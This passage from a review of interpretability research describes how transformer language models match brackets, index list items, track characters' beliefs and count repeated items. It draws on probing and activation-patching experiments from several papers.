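Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found that the attention patterns of their trained models looked compatible with a stack. A stack is a list in which a program adds each opening bracket at the end and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears, so the last entry is the next bracket to close. A head that attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket would be reading that last entry.

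However, a model can solve the same task with a head that attends equally to everything. The first layer can give each bracket a vector for its type and depth, with opposite vectors for matching brackets. When the head averages the vectors for "([]{()", the pairs "[]" and "()" cancel, leaving only "(" at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2. An MLP block can then read off the type of the deeper one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that such a solution exists for strings of any length. Models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

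Their ordinary two-layer models also developed very different attention patterns when trained from different random starting weights, although all of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training. On one test string, the average difference between two models' patterns was 2.2 to 2.3, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. Most of the models' patterns did not look like a stack. The models did less well on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, having trained on strings of fewer than 28. Training them to let matched brackets cancel improved their performance on the longer strings.

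A stack-like pattern can still be the real mechanism. In the two-layer models of Sharma and colleagues, the second-layer head puts about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. The attention pattern alone would not be enough evidence, but interventions support it. Blocking that link ruins the prediction. When the models were given corrupted strings, restoring the correct internal vectors before the second layer's attention repaired none of the errors, while restoring them after it repaired all of them.

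### How trained models close brackets in code

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained a model on Python with most of its weights forced to zero, which makes its computations easier to trace. One task was to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". An averaging head in an early layer attends evenly to all tokens and copies a signal from each "[", so its output is the average number of opening brackets per token. A later head acts as a threshold. It attends to an attention sink by default, but a strong enough signal moves its attention elsewhere, which makes the model write "]]".

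This circuit resembles the plus-one, minus-one head, but it doesn't subtract one for each closing bracket. It also doesn't correct for length, so it should confuse a long nested list with a short flat one. With one opening bracket in 20 tokens, the average is 0.05, the same as with two in 40. Gao and colleagues predicted such errors from the circuit and then produced them. The model wrongly wrote "]" after long nested lists, and an unmatched "[" in a comment made it write "]]" after a flat list. Making the list longer also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Other transformers may therefore use a similar average, though the shared error does not prove it.

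The same researchers found a different method for quotation marks. An early MLP block detects that a token opens a string and records whether the mark is single or double. A later head attends to that token and copies the quote type. For both tasks, the model could still do the task when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, but removing the circuit severely harmed performance.

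*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) compares two closely related tasks within one network: closing a quotation and choosing the type of a closing bracket. Both require detecting an opening mark and copying its type, but the extent to which a few components could account for the behavior differed sharply. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a model completes "< u , v" with a closing angle bracket, using a graph of 158 parts in which attention in three layers carries information from the opening bracket. In one test, the model shifted probability to other delimiters, such as a closing parenthesis, which suggests that it still registered an open bracket but no longer had information about its type.

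Larger models trained on general text or code often combine several unreliable methods. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on lines such as "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing parentheses. Their tokenizers have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the model has to choose how many to close in one prediction. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two, but all the GPT-2 models were always wrong when it was four.

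In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head near the end of the network favored the right token almost 100% of the time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time. This head mainly attends to the name of the first function whose parenthesis is still open. Most other components favor the right answer only for certain numbers of parentheses, or promote several answers at once. In some cases they outweigh the reliable components. When Rai and colleagues strengthened the most reliable components, accuracy in some models rose from 0% to around 100%. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) had already found heads in CodeLlama-7b that precisely track how many parentheses have closed, but do not always promote the right number of closing parentheses still needed.

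### A stack in the residual stream

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the most detailed account of bracket matching in a general language model. It tested Pythia-1B on strings with four types of bracket. Where a bracket should close, the model's top prediction was correct about 60% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

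The researchers divide the circuit into five stages. The first layer encodes the current bracket. MLP blocks in the next five layers, along with three attention heads, update a record of the open brackets. Later heads read the type of bracket that must close next, further components turn it into a closing bracket, and the last MLP blocks adjust the prediction. The record uses 24 dimensions to cover six levels of nesting. Each level has one dimension for whether a bracket is open there and three to distinguish the four bracket types. Removing these dimensions from the outputs of the components that write the record lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

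So the model uses the record, but the experiment does not show that it uses depth alone, because the same dimensions also hold the bracket types. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy when they removed only the directions for depth. One late head in Pythia-1B attends to the matching bracket based on its content. When Ji and colleagues replaced that bracket's key with one for another type, the head's attention to it fell by about two thirds. Even without this change, the matching bracket received the most attention in only 17.6% of cases.

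A probe on the third layer could also predict depth when the model's weights were still random, with an R² of 0.864. The averaging head suggests a possible explanation. An untrained head attends almost evenly, and opening and closing brackets already have different random vectors, so the average contains information about how many of each have occurred. By contrast, the R² for the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket was 0.034 before training and 0.684 afterwards.

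### Depth, indentation and tables in open models

In their study of Gemma-2 and Qwen3-4B, Bassi and Tomar also looked for feature manifolds like the one for character count. Their probes had the following accuracy on held-out tokens, at the best layer for each model:

| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column (0–8) | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Indentation (0–5 levels) | 94.3% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
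| Table row (0–14) | 74.6% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Bracket depth (0–10) | 53.8% | 52.5% | 57.3% |

Bassi and Tomar used a different measure, R², for the size of numbers in powers of ten, and the best value was between 0.54 and 0.69. The probes for bracket depth reached at least 99% on the training tokens, so they had mostly learned patterns that did not carry over to held-out data. Bassi and Tomar compare the held-out scores with a chance level of 9%, which assumes that all eleven depths are equally common. If they are not, always guessing the most common depth would score above 9%.

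Bassi and Tomar nevertheless count bracket depth among the clearest cases, because a single PCA direction accounts for over 90% of the variance among the average vectors for each depth. Their explanation is that the model can read depth, like a table column, from the token's identity, so attention heads do not have to construct it. But in "((", the same token is first at depth 1 and then at depth 2. These models add no position vectors to the input, so both brackets start with the same vector. If identity determined depth, the probe should also have done well on new tokens. Some tokens may be more common at certain depths, and Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes learned such correlations.

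The PCA result may mainly reflect a difference between tokens inside brackets and tokens outside them. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, while the average for depth 0 points in a different direction. If ten averages were exactly equal and the eleventh differed, one PCA direction would explain all the variance without putting the ten in any order. Some evidence does suggest finer distinctions, since one feature grows stronger with depth and another peaks at the greatest depth. The model could also use small differences between the averages. But the evidence that a curve represents depth is much weaker than the evidence that one represents the character count. The synthetic half of the data is also flawed, because it closes every bracket with ")", whatever the type of the opening bracket.

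The explanation has the same problem with table columns. The vertical bar that separates cells is the same token in every column, so the model has to work out the column from the bars before it, unless the contents of the cells identify it. Indentation may fit the explanation better, although Bassi and Tomar classify it as a quantity the model has to build from several tokens. Many tokenizers have single tokens for runs of spaces, so the first token of a line can directly indicate its indentation. A head would then only need to copy that information to the rest of the line.

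Bassi and Tomar also replaced the top three PCA directions of a token's vector with those of a token with a different value. For table columns in Gemma-2-9B, probe accuracy fell by 83 percentage points, from 94%, while replacing random directions made almost no difference. This shows that the probe relied on those directions. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge in the paper that they did not test whether the model would then write a different table cell or close a different number of brackets. In the abstract on the conference website, they describe the patching more strongly, as causal confirmation that the directions carry relevant information.

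Gurnee and colleagues also found table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 20 synthetic Markdown tables, in which vertical bars separate the cells. Some features are active on the bars of particular columns, and others on the first bar of particular rows. Because every bar is the same token, these features must depend on the surrounding text. They could, for example, help the model predict whether the next cell should contain a word or a number. In larger tables, the representations of row and column formed curves like the seam of a baseball, with the same ringing as the character count. The row and column are therefore readable in Haiku, but Gurnee and colleagues report no interventions on these features, so it remains open whether the model uses them to fill in a table.

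## How models index list items and the order in which things are mentioned

To answer the question in "Ann has the key, Bob has the map, Cara has the lamp. Who has the map?", a model has to connect "map" with "Bob". It can't have learned this connection in training, because the connection holds only in this text. The model has to represent who has what, as well as which people and objects occur, because the same words could describe a scene in which Ann has the map. Researchers call this the binding problem.

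One solution would be to add the same abstract marker to the vectors of "Bob" and "map", and a different marker to those of "Ann" and "key". The model would then retrieve what Bob has by finding the object with Bob's marker. The markers need no meaning of their own, since they only link each person to an object.

### Swapping the markers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested this idea mainly on LLaMA-30B, with short texts that place Alice in the capital of France, for example, and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They assumed that the vector of an object $a$ in pair $k$ is a sum,

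$$f(a) + b(k),$$

where $f(a)$ depends only on the object and $b(k)$, the marker, only on the pair. Applied to the key and the map, their swap works as follows:

1. Run the model on many texts of this form and average the vectors of the first objects, then those of the second objects. The objects differ from text to text, so their contributions average out, and the difference between the two averages is $\Delta = b(2) - b(1)$.
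2. In a new text, add $\Delta$ to the vector of "key" and subtract it from the vector of "map". The key now has the second marker and the map has the first.
3. Ask what Bob has. A model that matches markers should answer "the key", although the text says otherwise.

With two people and two countries, the model initially gave the right answer for the first person 99% of the time. Swapping either the countries' markers or the people's markers reduced this to 0%. Swapping both brought it back to 97%, because each person again shared a marker with the right country. The double swap is the most informative test because it changes more vectors than a single swap, so accuracy should have stayed low if swapping merely damaged the vectors. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

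Markers estimated on one task often work on another. In texts with three people and three countries, markers from a task about colored shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for markers estimated on the texts themselves and 33% for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

### From markers to an order index

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) that the markers language models use for list items follow the order of the text. They gave Llama-2-7B lists of seven objects in lettered boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and asked what one of the boxes contains. They then applied PCA to the vectors of the box letter in the question. In the middle layers, one direction arranged the boxes from the first in the text to the last.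 A box's position along this direction is its order index, an internal marker of whether an item came first, second, third and so on.

The researchers next moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps "map". Only the third of the six steps in this example missed its target, and the model answered "map" again instead of the fourth object, "coat". According to Dai and colleagues, such misses happen because each index covers a range of values, so a fixed step can stop short of the next range or jump over it.

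The order index was nearly as clear when the text stated no relation between the objects and the boxes, so the direction mainly encodes order. The model can use this order to match an object with its box.

When a text gives several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were each born and where each lives now, a single index is not enough. For such texts, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a grid with one index for the person and one for the relation. If Jose is the second person and residence the second relation, his current city belongs to cell (2, 2). When the researchers moved a city's vector across the grid in Llama-3-8B, the model's score for that city was highest in its own cell and fell gradually outside it. Disturbing the vectors along the grid lowered accuracy, while equal disturbances in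 random directions had little or no effect.

### Order, token position and number of items

If Ann had "the key to the old house by the river", Bob would come several tokens later but would still be the second person. Adding Cara to the end of a list of two raises the number of people to three but doesn't change Bob's index. In most lists, later items also have higher token positions, so an experiment has to separate index from token position.

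Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list. The value along the direction they identified still followed the order of the boxes and was almost unrelated to the length of the filler. That test alone does not rule out that the value tracks each box's distance from the question, because adding filler before the list does not change that distance.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested distance as well. Zhou gave models lists of facts about who eats what and measured how the vector at the last token of the prompt changes when the question is about the second person instead of the first. The average change over many lists is a vector that should mean "second instead of first", whatever the names and foods. In a new list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding it to the question about Petra should produce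 "amaranth". Zhou calculated such vectors for all twelve changes among four facts and recorded how often the model gave the predicted answer:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the order vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Insert the model's own vector for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| One fact has two subjects: order vector chosen by order of facts | 65.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
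| One fact has two subjects: order vector chosen by order of names | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random vectors of the same length produced the predicted answer in at most 0.01% of cases. The second row is an upper limit, since it replaces the last token's vector with the one the model computes for the other question. In Llama, the shared order vector falls far short of that limit, so it captures only part of what the model uses.

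The last two rows concern texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. The vector worked only when Zhou chose it by the order of the facts, so the index marks facts rather than names.

To separate order from distance, Zhou lengthened some facts and inserted filler between others. Where order and distance predicted different answers, the models chose the fact at the right place in the order more often than the fact at the right distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. When Zhou cut lists of eight facts short, the vector from the first fact to a later one kept almost the same direction, so the index does not depend on the list's length.

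An index that starts from the beginning of a list makes it easy to find the third item, but finding the third from last also requires the list's length. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between these tasks. Qwen3.5-9B almost always counted the letters correctly in lists of up to 20. In lists of 20, it named the letter at a given place from the start 83.9% of the time, but from the end only 16.1% of the time. So a model can report a list's length correctly and still fail to combine it with an index. Writing out intermediate steps helped larger models, raising the average accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B from 63% to 94%. These behavioral results are consistent with an index that starts from the beginning, but they don't show that such an index causes the gap.

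A model also needs an index when it writes a list itself. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. They asked for the letters inside every heart, for example, and copied the vector at a comma in one answer into another run. If the vector held a count of the letters written so far, the second run should skip that many matching panels. If it held the letters themselves, the second run should leave out those letters. If it held a place in the row, the second run should continue from there. At layer 20, in 98.4% of cases, the second run continued with the first match after the place the first run had reached. This index refers to places in an image, but it also separates order from a count.

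### Three ways to look up an answer

Dai and colleagues changed the order index in lists of seven objects, and Zhou did so in lists of up to eight facts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, intervened on lists of up to 20 items and found that models combine three lookup methods. Positional lookup uses the order index. Lexical lookup uses the word in the question, such as "map". Reflexive lookup uses a direct pointer to the answer, which the model computed in an earlier step.

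To see how an experiment can tell them apart, add a fourth person to the opening example, so that each method can predict a different wrong answer:

- First text: "Ann has the key, Bob has the map, Cara has the lamp, Dan has the coin. Who has the map?"
- Second text: "Bob has the lamp, Ann has the coin, Dan has the key, Cara has the map. Who has the key?"

The correct answers are Bob and Dan. A researcher runs the model on the second text, takes the vector at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and copies it into the run on the first text. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

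| Content of the copied vector | What the model looks for in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | The person with the map | Bob |
| Order index | The third person | Cara |
| Word from the question | The person with the key | Ann |
| Direct pointer | Dan | Dan |

The model would also answer "Dan" if the vector already contained the finished answer. To check for this, one can replace Dan in the second text with Eve, who does not occur in the first. The model would then answer "Eve" if the vector contained the finished answer, whereas a pointer would have no target in the first text. In their version of this test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model did not give the new word when they used the vector from the original layer, but did when they used the one from the next layer. The earlier vector must therefore have contained a pointer.

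The causal mask explains why a model would need a pointer. In "Bob has the map", the vector at "Bob" can't contain information about "map", which comes later. So the model can't answer "Who has the map?" by searching for a person whose vector contains information about the map. It first has to find the map, get a pointer to Bob there, and then follow it. "What does Bob have?" is simpler, because the vector at "map" can contain the name that came before it.

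In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups of items, the order index almost entirely determined the answer near both ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers were neighbors of the item that the index pointed to, which suggests that the index was still present but had become less precise. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeats the test on the same model and also finds that positional lookup works well near the ends and much less well in the middle.

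Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the combination with a formula for the score of item $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items selected by position, word and pointer. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ varies with the place in the list. The other two terms each favor a single item, with weights that also depend on the place. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely. Much of that poor score comes from requiring the position to be exact, since a blurred position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question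 asked for.

The geometry Zhou measured could explain some of the blur. In lists of eight facts, the points for later facts lie closer together. The gap between the last two points is 13% to 44% as large as the gap between the first two, depending on the model. Facts whose points lay close to others were also harder to reach with an order vector. This crowding resembles the loss of precision in Haiku's character count, but it does not explain why positional lookup recovers so strongly at the end of Gemma's lists.

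The mixture appears in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also separates order from the word in the question, finding that each has its own subspace of the queries and keys inside attention heads. The order index is distinct from token position, but long stretches of text weaken it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread about 10,000 tokens of filler through the list and found almost no positional information for items in its first half, except the first item.

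### Following what characters believe

Order indices also help models keep track of what characters in a story know. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container that the other can't see into. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

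Llama-3-70B finds the answer in two lookups. It gives each character, container and drink an order index, and by about layer 38 the vector at each drink also contains the indices of its character and container. The model takes the indices for Carla and the cup from the question and uses them to find the matching drink's index. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses that index to retrieve the word "coffee".

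The researchers tested the second lookup with another story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the vector at the last token of this story into the run on the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because the vector already contained that word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. An order index explains this result, since the copied vector indicated the first drink, which is beer in the original story. If the vector had contained only "Carla" and "cup", the answer would have stayed "coffee".

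Some stories also state whether one character can see what the other does. If Bob can see Carla, he should know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues copied the vectors of the sentence about visibility from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't. Doing this in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. They suspect that the model uses this sentence to look up the order index of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters weren't enough to determine what information it retrieves.

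## How models count repeated words and items

If a model gives each item on a list an order index, the index of the last item is also the number of items. Counting the list can still be harder than finding its third entry, because a count must be exact, while a slightly blurred index can still pick out the right item. Line breaking also tolerates small errors, unless the next word only just fits or is only just too long.

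### Why identical items are hard to count

Suppose an attention head can see only a list of $n$ apples. They all have the same key, so each gets a weight of $1/n$, and the head copies the same vector $v$ from each:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,v = v.$$

The output is the same for 5 apples as for 50, so later layers cannot distinguish the two lists. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) extends the argument to sequences of zeros and ones, where the output depends only on the ratio of zeros to ones. Two zeros and three ones give the same output as 20 zeros and 30 ones.

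A model can distinguish lists of the same repeated item by length if it can also attend to one different token, such as a start marker. The marker's share of the attention shrinks as the list grows, just as it does with token positions. Position information can also help when the list contains only apples, because the count then follows from the distance between the first and the last. It isn't enough for counting the apples in a list that includes other fruit.

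Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to output how often each letter occurs in a sequence, so that A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. They describe two strategies. In relation-based counting, each letter attends to its own copies, and the share of attention left for the start marker indicates how many there are. In inventory-based counting, the head mixes all the letters, and an MLP with one neuron for each letter of the alphabet extracts the current letter's total.

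If the alphabet has 32 letters and there is a start marker, the first strategy can work with a single neuron in the MLP block. Without the marker, models with standard attention came close to perfect accuracy only when they had at least about 32 neurons and 32 dimensions. Behrens and colleagues took one trained model with a marker and 99.9% accuracy, and varied only the marker's share of the mixture that the MLP block received. The predicted count changed with that share, so the model used it as its counter.

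Language models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, but their vectors have only thousands of dimensions. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies how this mismatch affects counting. If the vector has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have its own direction. For the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", a head that attends equally to every position then outputs 4/9 along the direction for "a", 2/9 each for "b" and "c", and 1/9 for "d". If the sequence length is known, multiplying these shares by it gives the exact counts.

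When the model has fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, the directions overlap, so every "b" also adds a little to the total for "a". Yehudai and colleagues prove that when the vocabulary is at least twice the number of dimensions, this method's error on some texts grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length. A model can avoid the overlap by attending only to copies of the token it is counting. Each of the $c$ copies then gets a weight of $1/c$, and an MLP block has to turn $1/c$ back into $c$. To do this exactly, the block needs a number of neurons proportional to the length of the longest text it must handle.

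In experiments, small transformers became less accurate when the vocabulary size exceeded the number of dimensions. Google's Gemini and Gemma models counted well in sequences of two symbols but much less well with larger vocabularies, regardless of the text's length. These limits apply to exact counting in a single pass, when the model can't write out steps or run a program.

### How far language models can count

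Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 models can count. They gave each model a comma-separated list of the letter "a", asked how many there were, and lengthened the list one item at a time. They disabled tools because a model that can run code could count any list. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time.

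Every model whose limit could be determined lost count at some point. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a limit of 317. Across the release years, the median limit rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models can read rose about 80-fold.

Accuracy collapses abruptly, typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the capacity, or about five items for a model with a capacity of 50. When Dai and Fan tested ten models five more times around this point, the limit usually moved by only a few percent, although individual answers varied. Tests that started from shorter lists varied more, and a single result could be 20% to 30% off.

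Some wrong answers are round numbers, and others miss the true count by exactly 100. Of the 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. Asking for the answer in words or with spaces between the digits did not remove these errors, so they don't occur when the model writes the final number. They may occur in the reasoning it writes before answering.

A model's counting capacity can depend heavily on the symbols used. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Changing the separator should make no difference to a model with an abstract counter that treats all items alike. Still, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) across 16 models and 11 combinations of item and separator.

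### A count that passes from item to item

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, examined how Qwen2.5-7B builds up a count along a list. They copied the vector of one item into a placeholder in a separate prompt that asked how many items there were. The vector of the third apple made the model answer 3, and the vector of the sixth made it answer 6. In lists of nine identical words, the model gave the matching number a probability of at least 84% at every position. With nine different words, the results were clear only for the first three or four.

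They then tested whether the model adds up the whole list at the end or continues from the latest count. For example, if one list has seven apples and another has five, they can replace the vectors of the first two apples in the short list with those of the last two in the long list. A model that adds up the whole list should still reach 5, while one that continues from the latest count should treat the next apple as the eighth and finish at 10. Qwen mostly continued from the latest count, with an effect of 0.90 on a scale up to 1. The effect was weak when they replaced only one apple (0.23), and also when the question came after the list (0.10 to 0.16), so that the model processed the apples before the request to count them.

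Larger counts became readable in later layers, with 1 to 9 appearing in order between about layer 5 and layer 16. This would be expected if the model keeps a running total that has to move up through the network as it grows. Such a total may explain why the model becomes unreliable beyond about ten items, but it can't easily explain models that count to several hundred, since they would need hundreds of layers. Those models may count in groups or estimate the total from averages.

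The counter also depends on the commas. Their vectors often indicated the count more clearly than the items' vectors did, and the third comma's vector already indicated 4. When Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's vector with the first comma's, the score for the right answer fell by 0.75 for identical items and 0.97 for different ones. A model that relies on separators like this could well count worse with an unusual one, such as a section sign.

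Mixed lists cause further errors. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the model's count at the last apple is 4, not 6, because the counter restarts after the oranges. If only one orange separates the apples, the counter usually continues. The model's answer also tends to follow the largest count anywhere in the list, which isn't always the count at the end.

### Whether a wrong answer hides a right count

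*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that models miscount because they fail to output a number they have represented correctly, not because they lose track of the items. When asked to count the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet in the layers where the wrong answer formed, linear probes on the last token's vector predicted the true number with an R² of at least 0.95.

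Venkatesh looked for the error with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector to show which token would score highest at that point. In all three models, the wrong number became the highest-scoring token at an MLP block 85% to 93% of the way through the network. Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites a correct count.

The experiments support this better in Llama-3.2-3B than in Llama-3.2-1B. In the 1B model, the lens showed 12 before the block and 8 after it for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the number was already wrong before the block in most cases. Switching the block off never corrected a wrong answer. For lists of 12 and 15 words, it only changed the answer from 8 to 16. In the 3B model, replacing the block's output with its average on lists of different words worked better. The answers for lists of 9, 10, 11 and 12 words became 9, 11,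 11 and 13. Separating the words with commas, new lines or vertical bars also restored the right count of ten in the 3B model, but not in the 1B model.

The probes could have succeeded by reading the length of the prompt, because the number of apples in these prompts equals the length of the list. Researchers can read position even from an untrained transformer. Qwen2.5-3B itself may not distinguish the two quantities. It counts ten apples correctly, but still answers 10 when a banana replaces the fifth apple.

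In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for letters within words, where list length is not an issue. They asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The answers 1, 2 and 3 were correct equally often, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet probes recovered letter counts from the early and middle layers, even for words not in the probes' training data. By copying internal vectors between prompts, the researchers found that the last MLP blocks, and sometimes the last attention heads, lowered the score of the right answer.

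Datta and colleagues describe these parts as suppressing the right answer. The result shows that late layers pull the model away from the right answer, but they may do so by favoring common answers rather than by cancelling a finished count. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" most of the time, and a block that always favors "1" would lower the score of the right answer whenever that answer is 2 or 3, even if the block did not respond to the letter count.

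*One fault or several*

One simple repair for late overwriting might be to find the block responsible and weaken it. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested such a repair after giving the same lists of 3 to 15 items to seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The models made different mistakes. Qwen2.5-32B often gave a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. In one set of lists, it counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists. Llama-3.1-70B usually counted too few, and OLMo-2-32B kept giving the same few answers.

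All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens, so splitting words into more tokens did not explain the errors. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% after shuffling the labels. A probe for the number the model wrote was less accurate, at 40% to 76%. However, the true-count probe failed on lists longer or shorter than those it was trained on, so it had not found a general scale for quantity.

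Ait Hou and colleagues tried to repair the errors by multiplying the output of a late MLP block by −0.5. This corrected about 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5-32B, 25% in Qwen2.5-14B and only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, even though Gemma also tends to turn odd numbers into even ones. In Qwen2.5-32B, the same change fixed 84 answers and broke 182. This suggests that the block does more in counting than overwrite correct numbers, since otherwise reversing its effect should have fixed more answers than it broke.

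Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, traces the problem to the final step from internal vector to written digit, where the direction that represents the count is poorly aligned with the directions that make the model write particular digits. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, likewise trace errors with single-digit counts to the geometry of the output. Garcia retrained only the part of the output matrix that produces digits. Accuracy rose to between 61% and 100%, depending on the task, when the model had to choose a digit, but stayed at 0% when it wrote freely. A small change to the attention weights raised accuracy in free writing to 83%, so at least part of the fault must lie before the output matrix.

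*Changing the count inside the model*

A probe that recovers the right number does not show that the model would use that number if nothing interfered. Dai and Fan tested this in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They could read the count from the last token of the prompt at every depth they examined. Rounding the probe's estimate gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time in the early layers, but this share was 20 to 50 percentage points lower by the last layer.

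They then changed the last token's vector along the direction the probe read, so that it indicated a different count. The answer stayed the same at almost every depth in all six models. When they instead copied the whole final-layer vector from another prompt, the model began its answer with the other prompt's number, even if they reset the vector's value along the probe's direction to what it had been before. The vector therefore determined the answer, but not through the direction the probe had found.

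Changing the represented count at all the items in the list, from the middle layers onward, did affect the answers of three of the six models, but not the other three. In the three affected models, moving the count by one shifted the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 on average, while random changes of the same size had little effect. The effect almost disappeared beyond a model's counting capacity.

The researchers also replaced the vectors of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a list of a different length, then let the list continue. As in the apple experiment, the model often continued from the other list's count. The model gpt-oss-20b reached exactly the predicted total 10 times out of 13, gemma-4-26b 9 times out of 20, and gpt-oss-120b 7 times out of 18. So some models use a count, but they take it from the items in the middle layers. A probe on the last token can read a related value that does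 not affect the answer.

This weakens the claim that models represent the right count internally but fail to output it. Results from lists that mix the counted item with others weaken it further. With these lists, Dai and Fan could read the count separately from the list's length, which answers the objection to the apple prompts. But their probe gave the exact count more often than the model did in only three of the six models. If the models always contained an exact count, the probe should have been more accurate in all six.

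List length also matters, because the model's count becomes imprecise on long lists. Beyond a model's counting capacity, no probe could read the exact count at any depth. In the early layers, the estimate still rose with the true number, but at about half its earlier rate or less in five models and hardly at all in the sixth. The case that a model has the right answer but fails to express it is therefore strongest for short lists, such as the lists of 15 items or fewer that Venkatesh and Ait Hou and colleagues used.

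### When written reasoning helps

A model that writes out its reasoning can store a number in the text and read it again later, so it doesn't have to do the whole count in one pass through its layers. But when Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some models gained or lost a great deal. Among the open models they examined, reasoning more than doubled the capacity of one and lowered that of another by 40%.

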